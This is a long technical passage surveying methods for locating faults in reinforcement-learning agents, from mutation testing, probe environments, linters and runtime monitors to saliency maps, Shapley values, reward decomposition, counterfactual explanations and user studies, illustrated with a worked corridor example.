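Mutation testing plants known faults in a program to see how many its tests detect. Each altered program is a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if it shows a difference from the original. For a trained agent, each test is a starting situation, such as the cart's initial position and the pole's initial tilt in CartPole.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, compare two mutation tools for reinforcement learning. The older one, RLMutation, plants faults in the agent's observations, the algorithm's code and the network. Their own tool, μPRL, plants eight types of fault drawn from forum posts and code repositories, such as a badly chosen discount factor or too little training. They trained ten faulty agents for each altered setting, along with ten originals with the same seeds, and compared each pair's successes and failures with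 a standard statistical test. If the original succeeds from all 50 starting situations and the faulty agent fails from five, the p-value is 0.056 and the mutant survives, meaning the fault goes undetected. With six failures, the p-value is 0.027 and the mutant is killed.

Thomas and colleagues then compared easy and hard starting situations. The easy ones were the 50 out of 200 random starts that the original agent handled with the most room to spare. For the hard ones, they trained a neural network to predict where an agent would fail and used it to choose 100 starts. The table gives the average share of pairs in which each set exposed the faulty agent:

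| Task and algorithm | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |

A developer who tested LunarLander agents only from easy starts would miss nearly all the faults. The larger number of hard starts may explain some of the rise from 8% to 73%, because six failures are enough for a kill whether there are 50 starts or 100, but it could hardly explain all of it.

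CartPole is a poor place to look for faults for a different reason. The task is so easy for PPO that it masks most bad settings. Only about 10% of the altered settings made PPO agents detectably worse, even when tested from the starting states used in training, and the CartPole figures in the table cover only those settings. A developer who tries new code on CartPole and sees a good agent has therefore learned little about whether the settings are right.

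On CartPole with DQN, both sets of starting states detected 90% of RLMutation's faults, so these faults can't be used to tell a thorough set of tests from a weak one.

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is, but it doesn't locate an unknown fault. Tests kill a mutant by distinguishing it from a fault-free original, which a developer with a broken agent doesn't have. μPRL also covers some components better than others. Thomas and colleagues proposed 15 types of fault but left out those that need custom code for each environment, including rewards that come too rarely and observations that aren't normalised.

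### Probe environments

A probe environment is a tiny artificial task with a known answer. Training on one takes seconds, so a developer can run many seeds. Developers run several probes in order, each adding one demand to the last. If the system passes the first two probes but fails the third, the fault is probably in the code that handles the demand the third one added. The sequence below assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and resembles one that Andy Jones proposed in a guide to debugging reinforcement learning.

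| Probe | Correct result | Wrong results and likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| One action, a fixed observation, one step, reward 1 | Value of 1 | Value near 10: the end-of-episode flag is missing. Value never moves: the value loss or its update is broken |
| As above, but the observation is randomly 1 or −1 and the reward equals it | Values of 1 and −1 | Value of 0 for both: the observation doesn't reach the network intact |
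| One action, two steps with observations 0 and 1, reward 1 at the end | Values of 0.9 and 1 | 1 and 1: no discounting. 0 and 1: value doesn't travel back |
| Two actions, a fixed observation, one step, rewards 1 and 2 | Agent picks the action worth 2 | Agent picks the other: a sign error in the policy update, or missing exploration |
| Two actions, observation randomly 1 or −1, reward 1 if the action matches it and 0 otherwise | Average reward of 1 | Average of 0.5: the program pairs actions with the wrong observations |

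Without the flag, the estimate in the first row converges to the solution of $V = 1 + 0.9V$, which is $V = 10$. On a real task, the developer wouldn't know the correct value to compare it with.

Small choices in a probe's design determine which faults it can catch. The fourth probe has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2. Suppose an agent without exploration starts with estimates of 0.2 for the worse action and 0.1 for the better one. It tries the worse action, gets 1, raises that estimate towards 1 and never tries the other, so it fails the probe. If the rewards were −1 and 1, the agent would get −1 from the worse action, lower that estimate below 0.1, switch to the better action and pass despite the fault. Even with rewards of 1 and 2, the agent passes if the untrained network happens to favour the better action. If the network is equally likely to favour either action at the start, running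 the probe with five seeds leaves a 3% chance of missing the fault.

The fourth probe also detects reward clipping. If the training program caps rewards at 1, both actions give the same reward and the agent can't learn to prefer the better one. Rewards of −1 and 1 wouldn't reveal the clipping, because it would leave them unchanged.

Passing all the probes rules out faults only in the code that they use. The probes last one or two steps, so they can't reveal network units that stop responding after a million updates, or a program that mistakes a time limit for a true ending. Their observations are also small. A network that handles 1 and −1 may fail when a spacecraft's position is 80 metres, so a developer could repeat the second probe with observations of 80 and −80 but the same rewards.

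The probes do not test the real task's reward function or observation encoding, because each probe uses its own. For example, if a delivery robot's encoding omits the parcel's label, its training code could be flawless and pass every probe, but the robot would still average 0.5 at the junction. Once the code passes the probes, a failure on the real task is more likely to come from the reward, the encoding, the environment or the settings.

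### Replacing one part with a trusted one

A developer can test the parts that probes leave out by keeping the real task and replacing the training program with a public one. If the public program succeeds with the same reward, observations and environment, the original program or its settings are, by the repair definition, a location of the failure. If both programs fail on the real task but succeed on a standard one, the reward, encoding and environment are the most likely locations.

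The comparison is only as reliable as the public program. Five popular versions of PPO gave very different results in the tests described earlier, and public libraries disagree about whether losing a life ends an Atari episode. A reward tuned to one algorithm can also fail with another. Before blaming the task, a developer should try more than one public program and check that they all treat the end of an episode the same way.

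If two programs are supposed to do exactly the same calculation, a developer can apply a much stricter test by training both with the same seed and checking whether the final network weights are identical. This requires no statistics, because nothing random differs between the runs. Gou and Lu used this test to check the software that connected their environments to the trainer. They compared nine pairs of runs, with the environments either inside the training program or behind the connection, and all nine pairs ended with identical weights. Developers can also use the test after tidying up code that should behave as before.

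The test works only on a single machine. When Gou and Lu moved the environment to another computer, two builds of the same physics engine differed by about $10^{-15}$ at the first step, and the weights no longer matched. The step ledger still worked because it compares two records of the same run.

A developer can also replace the agent with a script. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends trying several scripts before any training, including one that acts at random, one that does nothing, one that follows a sensible rule and one that is deliberately bad. If any of them produces impossible results, such as more users served than exist, the environment is faulty, since the training algorithm hasn't run yet.

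Scripts can also test the encoding, again without any training. At the junction, a script with access to the full state reads the parcel's label and earns 1 every time. A script that reads only what the agent receives can earn at most 0.5. The difference shows that the encoding leaves out something necessary. The method requires a task that somebody can solve with a script, and writing one is easy for a junction but hard for a walking humanoid.

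A script that takes random actions is a useful test when rewards are rare. If it never earns a reward in thousands of episodes, an untrained agent probably won't either. Bista also suggests comparing the delay before a reward with $1/(1-\gamma)$, a rough measure of how far ahead an agent looks. For a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this is 100 steps. The delivery robot that ran out of battery 160 steps after a wrong turn therefore had to learn from a penalty beyond this range.

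Ng's comparison of two trajectories and Booth and colleagues' use of value iteration follow the same principle.

### Checking the code without running it

Some faults are visible in the program's text. DRLinter, which Nikanjam and colleagues built on their catalogue of faults, checks for them without any training. It converts a DQN program into a graph whose nodes represent parts such as the environment, the Q-network, the target network and exploration. It then checks the graph against rules, each of which describes a pattern that signals a fault. For example, a program has to start the environment and then advance it step by step. If the graph has a node for starting the environment but no step node after it, DRLinter attaches a fault code to the program's node and lists the fault in its report. A check took 1.7 seconds on average on an ordinary desktop computer.

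Nikanjam and colleagues tested DRLinter on 21 faulty programs. They made 15 by planting faults in a working CartPole program, and the tool found all the planted faults. In the other six, which were real programs from Stack Overflow, it found 75% of the known faults (its recall), and everything it reported was a real fault (a precision of 100%). The paper's abstract gives these percentages for all 21 programs, but the detailed results show that they come from the six real ones. Those six contain so few faults that one more miss would have lowered the recall by more than 10 points.

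The test was also fairly easy. Nikanjam and colleagues wrote the rules to match their catalogue, and the six real programs came from the collection they had used to build it. The planted faults followed the same patterns, so the results don't show how DRLinter would perform on a new program with an unfamiliar fault. Every program tested was faulty, so the precision figure also doesn't measure how often the tool raises alarms about correct code, which a developer would want to know.

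DRLinter uses the definition that locates a fault by comparing the program with a specification. Its rules describe what a DQN program ought to contain, so it can detect that exploration is missing whether or not the agent's performance suffers. It also reports where to look, which a learning curve can't do. But no general rule describes the right reward for a football agent or the right observations for a spacecraft. The version that Nikanjam and colleagues tested also doesn't check the details of the network, and it works only on DQN programs written with two libraries.

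### Watching a run for warning signs

RLExplorer, by Bouchoucha and colleagues, monitors a program during training. It records quantities such as rewards, actions, network weights and the exploration rate, and raises a warning when one of them behaves suspiciously. Some of its checks are close to a specification. One tests whether the target network matches the main network when it is due for a refresh, and another recalculates the targets for Q-values. Other checks are rules of thumb:

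- an observation lies outside the range from −10 to 10
- an agent repeats the same action more than ten times in an episode
- the exploration rate falls too abruptly
- the policy changes too much between two updates

These limits suit some tasks better than others. The spacecraft's position of 80 metres would correctly trigger a warning about scale. But an agent that has to walk down a corridor of 20 cells would trigger a warning for repeating the same action, even though that action is correct. Users can change the limits, and Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that a warning may be false or have several possible causes.

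To test RLExplorer on real faults, its developers searched Stack Overflow for questions about reinforcement learning that included code and had an accepted answer. They found 426 questions but could use only 11 of the programs, mainly because few were complete enough to run. These programs contained 12 known faults, and RLExplorer identified ten (83%), including missing exploration in the CartPole program described earlier. It did not identify a wrong calculation of discounted rewards or the absence of some activation functions in a network. In the first case, it warned of a problem with learning but did not identify the cause.

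The sample is narrow, since nine of the 11 programs were for CartPole and ten used DQN or a close variant. Four of the 11 were also among DRLinter's six real programs, so the two evaluations are not independent. One of these four, a program for the video game Pong, had two faults. Both tools detected that exploration faded too quickly but missed the fault in the activation functions.

The 83% also doesn't measure how much a developer would have to read. For the program without exploration, RLExplorer gave the right diagnosis but also warned about the randomness of the agent's actions and the uncertainty of its predictions. Bouchoucha and colleagues reviewed the extra warnings and judged them relevant to the main fault. They didn't measure a false-alarm rate, which would have required programs whose faults were all known.

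### Did RLExplorer help people find faults?

Bouchoucha and colleagues also tested the tool with 15 people who worked on reinforcement learning. They planted five faults in a short DQN program for CartPole:

- wrong starting values for the weights
- wrong starting values for the biases
- actions chosen with the target network
- a target network that never got refreshed
- exploration that faded too fast

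Participants diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes of debugging by hand, then another 3.13 in 10 minutes with RLExplorer. The paper's headline result, that people found 3.6 times more faults with the tool, is the second figure divided by the first.

But the study doesn't measure localisation, because Bouchoucha and colleagues marked the position of every fault in the code to save time. Participants had to explain what was wrong at five marked places. In a real project, a developer faces hundreds or thousands of unmarked lines.

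The order of the two phases is another problem, because everyone used the tool after studying the same program for 15 minutes. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the program. Bouchoucha and colleagues tried to offset this by explaining the program to everyone beforehand and allowing less time with the tool. A control group that kept searching by hand for the last ten minutes would have shown how many faults people find just by spending longer.

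Even so, the rise from 0.87 to 3.13 faults in less time is large enough that familiarity probably doesn't explain all of it. A warning that names a likely cause may well help someone who is already looking at the right line. In the phase without the tool, six of the 15 participants diagnosed nothing in 15 minutes even though they knew where all five faults were, so knowing the location of a fault was not enough for them to recognise what was wrong.

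All five planted faults were in the network or the training code, and RLExplorer had checks for each kind. None was in the reward function or the observation encoding, so the study doesn't show whether the tool would help when a reward ranks behaviour wrongly. An agent that settles at a bad optimum can still have steady rewards, a sensible exploration rate and a stable policy.

### Deciding what to test first

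A developer needs an order in which to run the many possible tests. Bista recommends checking the environment first, then whether the reward agrees with the success metrics, then the code, then whether the results hold up across seeds and scenarios. The developer should tune the algorithm only after these checks. For each failure, the developer notes the symptom, proposes a mechanism, chooses a test that could disprove it, and only then picks a repair.

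Ng's advice for the helicopter follows the same order, from the simulator to the reward function to the learning algorithm. Neither source reports an experiment on whether this order saves time, but a simple argument supports it. Suppose a ten-minute check of the environment has a 10% chance of finding the fault, and a 50-hour search for better settings has a 40% chance. If the developer stops as soon as either finds it, starting with the environment takes about 45 hours on average, and starting with the search takes about 50. In general, the average time is lowest if the developer starts with the test that has the highest chance of success per hour. By this rule, tuning usually comes last, even when the settings are the most likely cause.

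Bista illustrates the procedure with invented figures for an agent that distributes internet traffic between two links. The agent earns a reward of 18.7, compared with 14.2 for the existing controller. But in heavy traffic the agent breaks the service agreement, because the slowest 5% of its deliveries take at least 31.8 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for the controller. A developer following the order would compare the reward with the delays before trying to replace PPO with another algorithm, and would discover that the reward gives too little weight to slow deliveries.

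The example contains a second fault. A safety filter changes some of the agent's actions before they take effect, but the log may keep only the proposed action, so the value function learns about actions that never happened. Bista suggests logging both versions and measuring the gap:

$$\frac{\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert}{\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert}$$

If the agent proposes sending 0.8 of the traffic over one link and the filter reduces this to 0.5, the gap is 0.375. A large gap late in training means the agent depends on the filter to behave safely. A step ledger would show the same discrepancy if the filter sat between its two recorders.

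Testing one layer at a time can reveal several faults before any of them is repaired. In the corridor with two treasures, where the program both clipped rewards and hardly explored, a developer who repaired one component at a time and judged each repair by the agent's success would have undone both repairs. Tests of a single layer avoid this problem because each has its own correct result. A script that walks to the far treasure should produce a reward of 10 in the training data, but clipping reduces it to 1. A count of visits shows that the agent never reaches that treasure by itself.

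Because the program discounts correctly and the reward arrives intact, none of these checks would detect the corridor's other failure, which needed both a lower discount factor and a smaller far treasure. To find it, the developer still has to train agents with different combinations of the two values or calculate what each treasure is worth after discounting.

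## What explanation methods show about a faulty agent

Explanation methods show a person or a program why an agent acts as it does. Some select video clips, some mark the parts of an image that influence an action, and others break a value estimate into parts or turn a neural network into readable rules. Developers can apply most of them to a finished agent, so they could avoid many of the training runs that other tests require.

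The corridor with two treasures makes a good test case because its faults are known. In the version where the far end varies, each episode lasts six steps. A treasure worth 1 is one step to the left, and the cell six steps to the right holds a treasure worth 10 in one episode out of twenty and a stone in the rest. Any of five faults makes an agent take the near treasure every time: clipped rewards, a discount factor of 0.3, too little exploration, an encoding that can't tell treasures from stones, or a network limited to cells within two steps.

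### Choosing which clips to watch

HIGHLIGHTS, one of the methods that Rachum and colleagues plan to include in their benchmark, picks short clips of an agent's most important moments. It scores each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, and shows the states with the largest gaps along with the steps around them. If all actions in a state are worth about the same, the choice hardly matters and the developer can skip that state.

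For a working agent that sees the big treasure, moving right from the start is worth 9.51 and moving left is worth 1, a gap of 8.51. When the far cell holds a stone, stepping right and coming back for the near treasure is worth 0.98, so the gap is only 0.02. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore pick the rare walks to the right from among hundreds of identical steps to the left. For a faulty agent, every clip shows a step to the left and a reward of 1, whichever of the five faults it has. The scores separate one fault, a discount of 0.3, from the others. With that discount, stepping right and coming back is worth 0.09 and the gap is 0.91, while the other four faults leave the gap at about 0.02.

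With HIGHLIGHTS, the developer has no say in which clips appear. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, describe a system that searches for clips matching a user's query. It first records a library of episodes. An expert writes short functions that label each frame as true or false for properties such as "in lane 1" or "behind a car". Users then choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The system translates these choices into temporal logic, which has operators such as "next" ($X$) and "until" ($U$). A request for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 and stays behind another car until it reaches lane 4 becomes

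$$\text{lane-1} \wedge \text{behind} \wedge X(\text{behind}\ U\ \text{lane-4})$$

The program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels frame by frame and stops at the end of the first matching stretch. The frame where it stops is the clip's last frame, and a reversed automaton finds the first. The menus for a highway simulation allow 30,000 different queries.

In the corridor, a request to ASQ-IT for clips that end at the big treasure would return nothing under any of the five faults. ASQ-IT treats the reward function and the policy as black boxes, so it can't show why the clips are missing. Running the same search on clips recorded during training would reveal more. An agent that starts with random actions reaches the far end in one episode out of 64, so such clips would eventually appear under every fault except missing exploration.

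### Turning the policy into rules

VIPER converts a network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The network plays some episodes, and a program trains a tree to choose the same actions. The tree then plays, and the program adds the states the tree reached to the training data, labelled with the actions the network would have chosen. States with a large gap between action values get more weight in training, because a wrong action there loses more reward.

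For all five faulty agents, the tree would consist of the single instruction to move left, because the agents almost never visit other cells and the tree has nothing else to imitate. A developer could learn more from the method by placing the agents in other cells while the big treasure is there. In theory, an agent with a discount of 0.3 would keep going right from the second cell, where the big treasure is worth 0.27 to it and the near treasure 0.09. Agents with clipped rewards, the poor encoding or the short-sighted network would do so only from the third cell. The rules would distinguish the low discount from these three faults but not the three from one another, and the developer would have to calculate all these values to interpret the difference.

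### What a saliency map measures

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compute one by blurring a small region and checking how the output changes. The altered image is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $I$ is the original image, $A$ a blurred copy, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The saliency of the spot is

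$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the list of the policy network's raw outputs, one per action, before the program converts them into probabilities. If blurring the ball in Pong changes two outputs from 2 and 1 to 1.4 and 1.3, its saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.225$. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction. Greydanus and colleagues use a blur because covering a region with a grey square would add edges and colours of its own. Replacing $u$ with the value estimate gives a separate map for the value function.

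A region can have high saliency without affecting behaviour. If blurring it raises both outputs by 1, the formula gives a saliency of 1, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the outputs. SARFA, a later variant covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scores regions by specificity and relevance, which roughly means it counts only effects on the action in question.

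Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents with a known weakness. They added a row of pixels to Atari frames that revealed the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random pixels instead. The two groups looked the same when they played, but the maps showed that only the first group relied on the extra pixels.

A map can also lead a developer to a fault that it doesn't show. In MsPacman, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts, which kept catching them. Greydanus and colleagues therefore checked the reward function and found that being caught gave a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. They suspect the rewards were too sparse for the agents to learn to avoid ghosts. But an agent whose encoding made ghosts invisible would also have ignored them, so the map alone couldn't show that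 the reward was at fault.

The corridor has the same ambiguity. The far cell is highly salient for a working agent but has little or no saliency for a faulty one, so the developer learns only that the faulty agent ignores the treasure. Two further checks narrow down the cause. If the observations for a treasure and a stone are identical, the encoding is at fault. If the observations differ but an untrained copy of the network gives exactly the same output for both, the information can't get through the network. If the untrained copy's outputs differ, the cause probably lies in the rewards, the discount or the exploration.

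### Stories that experiments don't support

In Pong, one agent often won with a shot that the computer opponent couldn't return. While the agent set up this shot, the map highlighted little besides its paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of moves and overfitted to this opponent. Their explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the map.

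Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers too rarely test such interpretations. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Two of those three involved changing what the agent saw, and the other relied on saliency maps from additional runs of the game.

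Atrey and colleagues also object to making the maps by blurring or masking pixels. This produces images that the game could never show, and a network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. They instead changed the state of the game and let the game draw the image. They tested three popular kinds of saliency map on agents trained with A2C.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known claim, agents learn to aim the ball through tunnels in the wall, and the high saliency of a tunnel in a partly broken wall seemed to confirm this. If the claim were right, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell in some positions and rose in others. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern, so the saliency depended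 on the location as well as the tunnel.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to tell where it was in the game. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers, using 50 samples. Each change affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they gave almost no indication of how much harm a change would do.

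The third claim, based on a pattern Atrey and colleagues had noticed while watching the game, was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. In 1,000 frames, the relationship was weak and its direction varied between enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was almost zero for all five (between −0.06 and 0.04).

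These experiments show that a convincing interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, but they cover only two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often this happens. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which a developer then has to test by changing the game.

### Comparing maps across many agents

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to this criticism by replacing individual maps with measurements. They start with a network's output and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. Then they add up the shares within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average over a fixed set of 50 images. They call an object's share its attention. Because the images stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares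 must come from the network's weights.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents to play Breakout with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but only about 20% in PPO and A2C. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The learning curves did not show this weakness, since QR-DQN scored about as well as PPO and A2C in the normal game.

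Atrey and colleagues asked for this kind of experiment, and here the prediction from the maps held up. The experiment doesn't fully locate the cause, though, because each algorithm used its own settings, and Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the replay memory, which PPO and A2C don't have.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with two balls to test the influence of the reward function. In one variant, the second ball earned nothing, and in another, the agent got a reward for hitting it. The images and the algorithm (A2C) were the same. Agents paid most attention to the first ball when the second earned nothing, and to the second ball when hitting it was rewarded. Across 50 agents per variant, the two groups hardly overlapped. When an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one it had paid more attention to.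 Agents that earned nothing for the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes chased it.

So saliency can reflect a difference in rewards when everything else is the same. A developer with one faulty agent doesn't have this comparison. If the second ball gets a lot of attention, the reward function may assign it value, or the network may have failed to learn that it is worthless.

Their third experiment is weaker evidence. Agents controlling simulated arms that had to press coloured buttons relied more on joint positions than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained others with buttons that moved by up to 10 cm. These agents attended more to the buttons, but their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons. The result shows that the task affects attention, but not that using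 vision more would improve an agent's performance.

### Sharing the credit among features

Shapley values, which average over every order of adding components, can also divide responsibility for an action among the features of an observation. For a set of features $F$, the credit of feature $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

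where $v(C)$ is, for example, the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in $C$.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction, where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. One agent follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise picks at random. Seeing the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. Another agent turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance of 10 miles. Whichever it sees first raises the probability by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. Both agents turn right every time they see the full sign, so the credits show a difference that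 would not be visible in a video.

The method has to specify how an agent acts when it doesn't know a feature. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the visited states that match the known features. This can give credit to a feature that the network never uses. If a car's speed always rises with its engine noise, and the policy depends only on speed, noise still gets some credit because it indicates the speed. A developer could avoid this by drawing the missing values independently of the known ones, but the network would receive combinations that never occur, such as a fast car with a silent engine. Blurred images pose a similar problem.

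Beechey and colleagues also distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcome and predictions of that outcome. If the left and right routes from the junction are equally long, the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels. A developer who sees only that the sign influences the action might waste time on a feature that makes no difference to the return.

At the start of the corridor, a working agent that sees the big treasure goes right with probability 1. Without knowing the far cell's contents, it would go right with probability 0.05, the share of episodes with a treasure there. The far cell therefore gets a credit of 0.95 for the decision. A faulty agent goes right with probability 0 either way, so the credit is 0 under all five faults. Shapley values give this result more precisely than a saliency map, but they don't explain why the treasure is irrelevant to the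 agent. They also take a lot of computation. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, which is why *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses approximations.

### Separate values for separate rewards

Reward decomposition learns one value function for each term of the reward and adds them up to choose an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

According to Rachum and colleagues, reward decomposition shows what an agent is optimising for and what it neglects. If we ignore discounting, the football agent that touched the ball fifty times and never scored would have a term of 5 for touches and 0 for goals, so a developer would see at once that the return came from touches. Unlike the methods described so far, reward decomposition requires extra learning, either by building the separate value functions into the agent before training or by fitting them to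 the finished policy afterwards.

In the corridor, one term could cover the near treasure and another the big one. At the starting cell, the big treasure's term is close to 0 for every faulty agent that has learned accurate values, because an agent that steps right turns back at once. The term becomes informative when the developer places the agent further along the corridor. The table gives its value for moving right in an episode with the big treasure:

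| Fault | One step from the big treasure | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.80 |
| Clipped rewards | 1 | 0.98 |
| Discount of 0.3 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Same code for treasures and stones | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Network limited to two cells | 10 | 0.49 |
| Too little exploration | Untrained guess | Untrained guess |

Clipping is directly visible, because the value beside a treasure worth 10 is 1. With the low discount, the value falls from 10 to 0.90 over two steps, a factor of 0.3 per step. The poor encoding doesn't distinguish the treasure from a stone, so the network learns the average of their values, even when the agent is beside the treasure.

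This works well partly because the developer knows what the values should be. The near treasure is also out of reach from these cells, so the ordinary Q-value would show the same numbers. In a task where an agent can collect several rewards from the same place, only the separate terms would show which term was too low.

### Asking what would have happened

Counterfactual methods compare what an agent did with an alternative. A counterfactual state is a state modified so that the agent would have acted differently. The earlier calculations showed that a treasure of 412 is large enough to make an agent with a discount of 0.3 walk right, if the agent is trained with that treasure. A network already trained with the smaller treasure has never received 412 as an input and could respond to it in any way. A counterfactual state may therefore show how the network handles unfamiliar inputs but little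 about the fault.

A counterfactual outcome is what would have followed from a different action. If the developer makes the agent walk right in an episode with the big treasure, the reward is 10 instead of 1. This confirms that the agent missed a better option, but the result is the same under all five faults. The developer can detect clipping by also checking the reward that reaches the training algorithm, because clipping makes it 1 for either treasure.

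*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) combines counterfactual outcomes with separate reward terms in a clone of Super Mario Bros. A user can pause the game and ask, for example, why the agent didn't jump. The program simulates two seconds of play for each action, adds up the reward from each term, and names the term with the largest total as the agent's next goal. If two seconds covered only three steps in the corridor, the big treasure would never appear in the answer.

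Their system also tells users whether a situation is safe or dangerous, but it decides this from the reward function, which gives dangerous states negative rewards. If a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in a collision penalty, the system would describe the collision as safe. An explanation that relies on the reward function can therefore hide a fault in it.

Newer methods use language models to choose the questions. Rachum and colleagues describe AXIS, a method published in 2026 in which a language model queries a simulator about alternative actions and writes an explanation in plain language. The model can follow up on a surprising result, which a fixed menu of questions doesn't allow, but its evidence still comes from the simulator. In the corridor, the simulator could show that walking right would have earned 10, and the model might conclude that the agent prefers a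 quick reward to a larger one that takes longer. That explanation would read equally well for all five faults but would be right only for the low discount.

### The finished policy and the process behind it

Two of the corridor's five faults, the poor encoding and the short-sighted network, are still present in the agent after training, so a developer can test them by changing an input and checking what effect it has. The clipping, the discount and the exploration schedule operate only during training. If the developer corrected these three afterwards without retraining, the agent would still step left every time, provided it kept choosing the action it rates highest.

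Video summaries, decision trees, saliency maps and Shapley values for behaviour all describe the finished policy. They can't detect a fault in training directly, and different faults can produce the same policy. Reward decomposition reveals more about training because value estimates contain some information about the rewards and discount factor that produced them, but it is unreliable for cells the agent never visited.

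A developer can look at the training process instead. Deshpande's tool Vizarel displays an agent's replay memory as a map, with similar states close together. Selecting a group of points shows the distribution of its actions or rewards. Another view plots the gap between each value estimate and its bootstrapped target at each step of an episode, next to an image of the state.

If the agent explored too little, a map of the corridor's replay memory would have no points near the far end. If rewards were clipped, the points at the big treasure would have rewards of 1, provided the program clips rewards before storing them. The low discount would be harder to spot, because the stored steps would look normal and the value estimates would match their targets. PPO discards each batch of experience after a few passes, so a developer must save the data separately during training to inspect it this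 way.

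## Whether explanations help to find and repair faults

The calculations for the corridor show what information an explanation contains, but not whether people can use it. Researchers test this by giving people an agent with a known fault and checking whether they notice the fault, name its cause or repair it. Someone who succeeds at one task may fail at the others. A driver can notice that a car pulls to the left without knowing why, and a mechanic can fix it by replacing the whole steering system without finding the bent part.

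### Spotting an agent that can't see itself

Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, recruited 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning and showed them two agents that played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens. One agent was normal, and the other received images with the ship blanked out, so it couldn't see its own position. After 160 million steps of training, the flawed agent scored almost as well as the normal one, so its score didn't reveal the fault.

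The researchers had to try several faults before they found one that people couldn't spot on video. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and an agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from the images had no visible effect, because the agent learned where they were.

Each participant watched a video of each agent, said which one malfunctioned, and chose what it was blind to from a list of four objects. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and answered both questions again. Each explanation showed a frame from the game, a second frame in which the agent would have acted differently, and the differences between the two. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second frame by altering the first. For the other half, a program searched 25 million recorded steps for the most similar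 real frame in which the agent had acted differently.

| Altered frames | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked it after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Real | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

In the group shown generated frames, nobody named the ship as the missing object after watching the videos, but 60% did after seeing the explanations. Random guessing among the four objects would have produced seven or eight correct answers before the explanations, so people probably thought this fault unlikely until they saw the frames.

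The drop in the other group could be due to chance. Olson and colleagues write at one point that both kinds of explanation helped significantly, but their counts contradict this for the real frames.

The network's frames were probably more useful than the real ones because they altered each image only slightly. In every altered frame for the faulty agent, the ship stayed where it was, which was a strong clue. Real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the fault. Atrey and colleagues object to explanations built from images that the game could never produce, but here only the artificial images helped.

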